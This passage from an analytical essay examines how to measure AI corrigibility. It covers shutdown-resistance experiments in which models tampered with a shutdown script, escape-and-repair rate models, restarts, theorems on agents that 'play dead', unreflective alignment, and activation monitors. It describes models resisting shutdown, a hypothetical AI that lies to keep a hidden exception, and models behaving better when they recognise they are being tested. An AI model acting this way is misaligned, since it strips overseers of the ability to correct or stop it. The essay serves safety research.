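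Most of what OpenAI promised concerns procedure. Bu (2026) reports in the Chinese article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone outside the team that wrote a safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a newly found security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI follows a prepared plan for pausing the affected runs. This last rule specifies in advance what sort of discovery would end the developer's reliance on its argument, which a rating of "low" leaves open. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it depends heavily on security and on restricting what models can reach.

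### Direct tests of shutdown

None of these statements gives a rate at which a model ignores orders to stop. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has measured something close to one. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could accept this or tamper with the shutdown script. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes tampered with it. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even when told explicitly not to interfere. The rate depended strongly on the instruction's wording and placement.

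These failures happened at the first opportunity, without a rare run of accidents, so they are not evidence of metastability. They do show that a rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. Each trial also lasts only a few maths problems, so we can't infer from even 100,000 trials what a model will do after hundreds of turns. Jones and colleagues' multiple-choice question about temporary shutdown took only one turn.

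People now use models for much longer than that. In Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), a software developer describes leaving the model to work unattended overnight for more than 18 hours. A claim about shutdown that covered his use would have to rest on tests that give the shutdown order late in runs of about that length. At 18 hours each, 3,000 runs would take just over six years on one copy of the model, or a little over two days on a thousand copies running in parallel.

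### Lasting until the next correction

Corrigibility has to last only until the next correction, because a correction can restore it. This makes it less of a problem if an agent can never earn trust for longer than its longest test.

Suppose a corrigible agent escapes at a rate λ, and people restore an escaped agent at a rate μ. Let c be the fraction of time the agent is corrigible. In the long run escapes and repairs balance, so cλ = (1 − c)μ, which gives

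c = μ/(λ + μ).

The three-state agent takes 51,100 steps on average to escape. If people need 100 steps on average to repair it, it is corrigible 99.8% of the time. If the tester has underestimated its escape rate by a factor of ten, the figure is still 98%. A developer who repairs quickly can therefore tolerate considerable uncertainty about λ.

This reply works only if an escape does limited harm before the repair. A good average over the year would not have restored Yue's emails. Repair also cannot begin until someone notices the escape. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, during training and testing, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it reports that staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm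 within 30 minutes. Neither target covers the time before the concern comes to light, which could be most of the delay for a quiet escape.

The reply also assumes that an escaped agent allows the repair. A participant in an online discussion of the basin claim compared corrigibility to a space probe that the ground crew can reach only by radio. As long as the probe's software responds to the radio and accepts new programs, the crew can fix almost anything, even an awkward programming language they uploaded by mistake. But if they upload instructions that don't work at all, the probe stops responding to signals. The crew's wish to fix the probe is what returns it to good behaviour, and that wish has no effect once they can't reach the software.

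Let q be the share of escapes that block repair. On average 1/q escapes occur before one of them is permanent, and each takes a time 1/λ to arrive. The mean time to permanent loss is therefore

1/(λq) + (1/q − 1)/μ,

where the second part is the time spent on repairs. When repair is quick, this is close to 1/(λq). The table uses the three-state agent, with 100 steps per repair.

| Share of escapes that block repair (q) | Mean time to permanent loss, one copy (steps) | First such loss among 1,000 copies (steps each) | Repaired escapes needed to put q below this value | Mean time to collect them (steps) |
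|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 510,000 | 510 | 30 | 1.5 million |
| 1% | 5.1 million | 5,100 | 300 | 15 million |
| 0.01% | 510 million | 510,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 billion |

A clean record contains no escapes, so it gives no information about q. A tester who knows nothing else must allow for the possibility that q is 1, which makes her limit on permanent loss no better than her limit on λ. She could cause escapes on purpose, for example by giving the agent a long history of ignored orders, and see whether it then accepts correction. But this would measure q only for escapes she knows how to cause, and the ones that block repair may well be of a kind nobody has thought of.

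Christiano's claim about a broad basin is largely a claim that q is small, since his corrigible agent wants its overseer to find and fix its errors. Another participant in the discussion agreed that most flaws would correct themselves this way, but argued that some would not and that one of these would appear given enough time. His example was the AI that made an exception for its supervisor's friend. If the supervisor ordered it to obey her without exceptions, it would keep this one and lie about it.

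The first participant objected that AI systems do not develop flaws spontaneously, and that a largely corrigible system would help people search for any it had. The second answered that developers train systems on measures that don't exactly match corrigibility, so a flaw can develop while measured performance improves. A joint search would also have to anticipate ideas the system has not had yet. The formula supports the second participant in that, for any fixed λ and q above zero, permanent loss is eventually certain. It doesn't imply that the loss will come soon. At q = 0.01%, a single copy that gets one order a minute would last almost a thousand years on average, though a thousand copies would suffer their first permanent loss within about a year.

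### When restarting helps

A developer can also end each conversation after a set number of turns and start a new one. Whether this makes escapes rarer depends on how the hazard changes with time. The table gives the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 turns of work.

| Hazard per turn | One run of 1,000 turns | Twenty runs of 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for 50 turns, then 1% | over 99.9% | 0% |
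| 0.1% throughout | 63% | 63% |
| 1% for 10 turns, then zero | 10% | 87% |

If the hazard rises during a conversation, restarting keeps the agent in its safer early period. If the hazard is constant, restarting doesn't change the risk. If it falls, each restart returns the agent to its most dangerous period. Restarts would therefore make Bogdanov and colleagues' agents with an early spike in hazard fail more often. A developer needs a hazard curve for her own agent before deciding whether to use restarts.

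Restarting can still be worthwhile at a constant hazard, because it can end an escape that has already happened. An escape that exists only in a conversation's text ends with the conversation, so with a restart every 50 turns it lasts about 25 turns on average. The agent doesn't have to cooperate if separate software carries out the restart.

A restart doesn't change the weights, so it can't remove a tendency that retraining has introduced. It also doesn't erase what the agent has stored, so an agent that wrote an exception into its notes would read it again at the start of the next conversation. Clearing the notes would remove the exception, along with anything useful the agent had learned and stored there. A restart also deletes any instruction the user gave during the conversation, such as Yue's rule about waiting for approval, unless the software copies it into the new one.

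### Guarantees for nearby environments

Testers can gather some evidence without waiting for an escape. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment will behave equally well in a slightly different one. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities and may earn a reward. Some states count as shutdown, and the agent cannot leave them once it enters.

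Their first theorem concerns agents that come close to earning the highest possible reward. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy within ε of the best reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy that is within ε/2 of the best and doesn't "play dead" reaches shutdown in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar here if they offer similar rewards and their actions lead to similar states.

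Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. For example, a change to an agent's computer might add a sleep mode that earns the same reward as being off and from which the agent can occasionally wake. The new environment can be as close to the old one as we like by the measure of similarity, yet an agent that chooses sleep may keep waking forever and never shut down. Gunter and colleagues therefore had to assume that the agent does not play dead, so a developer who relies on the theorem has to rule out this behaviour by other means.

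The second theorem is meant for language models and doesn't involve rewards. Each state combines a numerical representation of the model's input with other information about the situation. The actions are tokens, and the policy is the model itself. If small changes in the input can change the model's output probabilities only by a limited amount, then a small change in the environment can reduce the probability of shutdown only by a limited amount. This limit is larger for an agent that takes longer to reach shutdown, because it passes through more states where the change can affect it.

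Both theorems need a good deal to be true already:

- The agent must accept shutdown in the first environment. Gunter and colleagues offer no way to establish this, and if the evidence is a finite test, all the limits of the test carry over.
- The policy must be fixed. An agent's memory can count as part of its state, but then the two environments are close only if the contents of the memory are close too.
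- The environment must have a finite number of states. The first theorem also requires that the developer know the reward the agent pursues and that the agent be nearly optimal at earning it. Gunter and colleagues themselves consider this extremely unlikely for goals in the real world.
- For the second theorem, inputs in use must resemble inputs in testing.

Their definition of safety is also weaker than corrigibility. An agent can resist for a while, or influence the decision to shut it down, and still count as safe if it eventually shuts down. A developer can tighten the definition by counting only shutdowns that happen within, say, five minutes of deployment.

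The second theorem limits the drop in the probability of safe behaviour, which can be small even when the risk of harm has multiplied. When Angell and colleagues reworded one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose 300-million-fold, but the chance of a safe answer fell by only 0.15 percentage points. A limit of one percentage point would have allowed this change. A developer would need a far tighter limit for an agent that receives millions of orders.

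Even so, the theorems address changed conditions, which longer tests can't do. For Gillen's ship, a proof that a small change has a small effect would extend the lake results to slightly different conditions, but an ocean storm is a large change.

### Alignment that no one has examined

A model might behave well only because it has never thought hard about one of its aims. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for early signs of this problem. They call a property reflectively stable if an AI that could modify itself would choose to keep it. Their concern is an agent whose good behaviour lacks this stability, and they describe how it could fail:

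1. To do long tasks, an agent has to notice when a plan isn't working and step back to reconsider it.
2. The most general rule for this is to reconsider any part of the plan if doing so, with everything the agent now knows, would change what it does next.
3. A high-level aim, such as accepting correction, is also part of the plan. If the agent would abandon this aim on reflection, the rule leads it to reflect and then to abandon it.

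Such an agent would pass every test until it examined the aim, and would then change suddenly. Improving its planning would make the change more likely, because better planners more readily find the parts of a plan that need re-examining.

Lucassen and colleagues measured stepping back and preference stability separately. In one experiment, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the standard formula if that failed. They interrupted the model at intervals to ask whether it should switch, then compared its answers with when it actually switched. Other experiments tested how well models adapt their plans on a simple gambling task and how strongly they prefer to resolve inconsistencies in their preferences. More capable models followed the rule for stepping back more closely, and their preferences were less stable.

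The evidence is thin. The stepping-back and preference experiments used only two models, both now old, and a link seen in only two models could have many causes. Switching methods in algebra is also very different from giving up an aim. Lucassen and colleagues meant to use only equations that can't be factored, but in their example transcript the model factors the equation completely and switches to the formula anyway. At least some of the switches they recorded were therefore not responses to a failing plan. They present the mechanism as speculation about future models. Their method could still be useful with current models, because a tester could measure both ingredients in short sessions. She could learn from the results that λ might rise with the next, more capable model, but she could not work out the value of λ from them.

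### Reading the internal state

A model's activations may show that something is wrong before its behaviour does. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI now runs classifiers on these activations at every token a monitored model produces. When a classifier flags a possible problem, automated investigators examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. The company estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

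Activations can also help a tester judge how far to trust a clean test record. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the system card which reports that Anthropic dampened the internal signals that accompany the model's recognition that it is being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, so the ordinary tests had probably made the model look somewhat better than it was. How much better is uncertain, because damping may leave some of the recognition in place and may also disturb the model in other ways.

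A developer who relies on such readings assumes that the signal accompanies the failure she cares about, even late in a long session and after retraining. To check this she needs examples of the failure, and if the refusal she is worried about has never happened, she has to use staged ones. A classifier trained on open defiance might miss an AI that quietly makes an exception for a friend. Lu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they cap activations, namely that a position on one axis captures the behaviour worth protecting.

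A warning that comes only at the moment of escape could shorten the time before someone repairs the agent, though it would not make escapes rarer. To measure that benefit without waiting for a natural escape, a developer can plant failures at random points in long sessions and record how soon the monitor raises an alert. This gives an estimate of μ for the planted failures.
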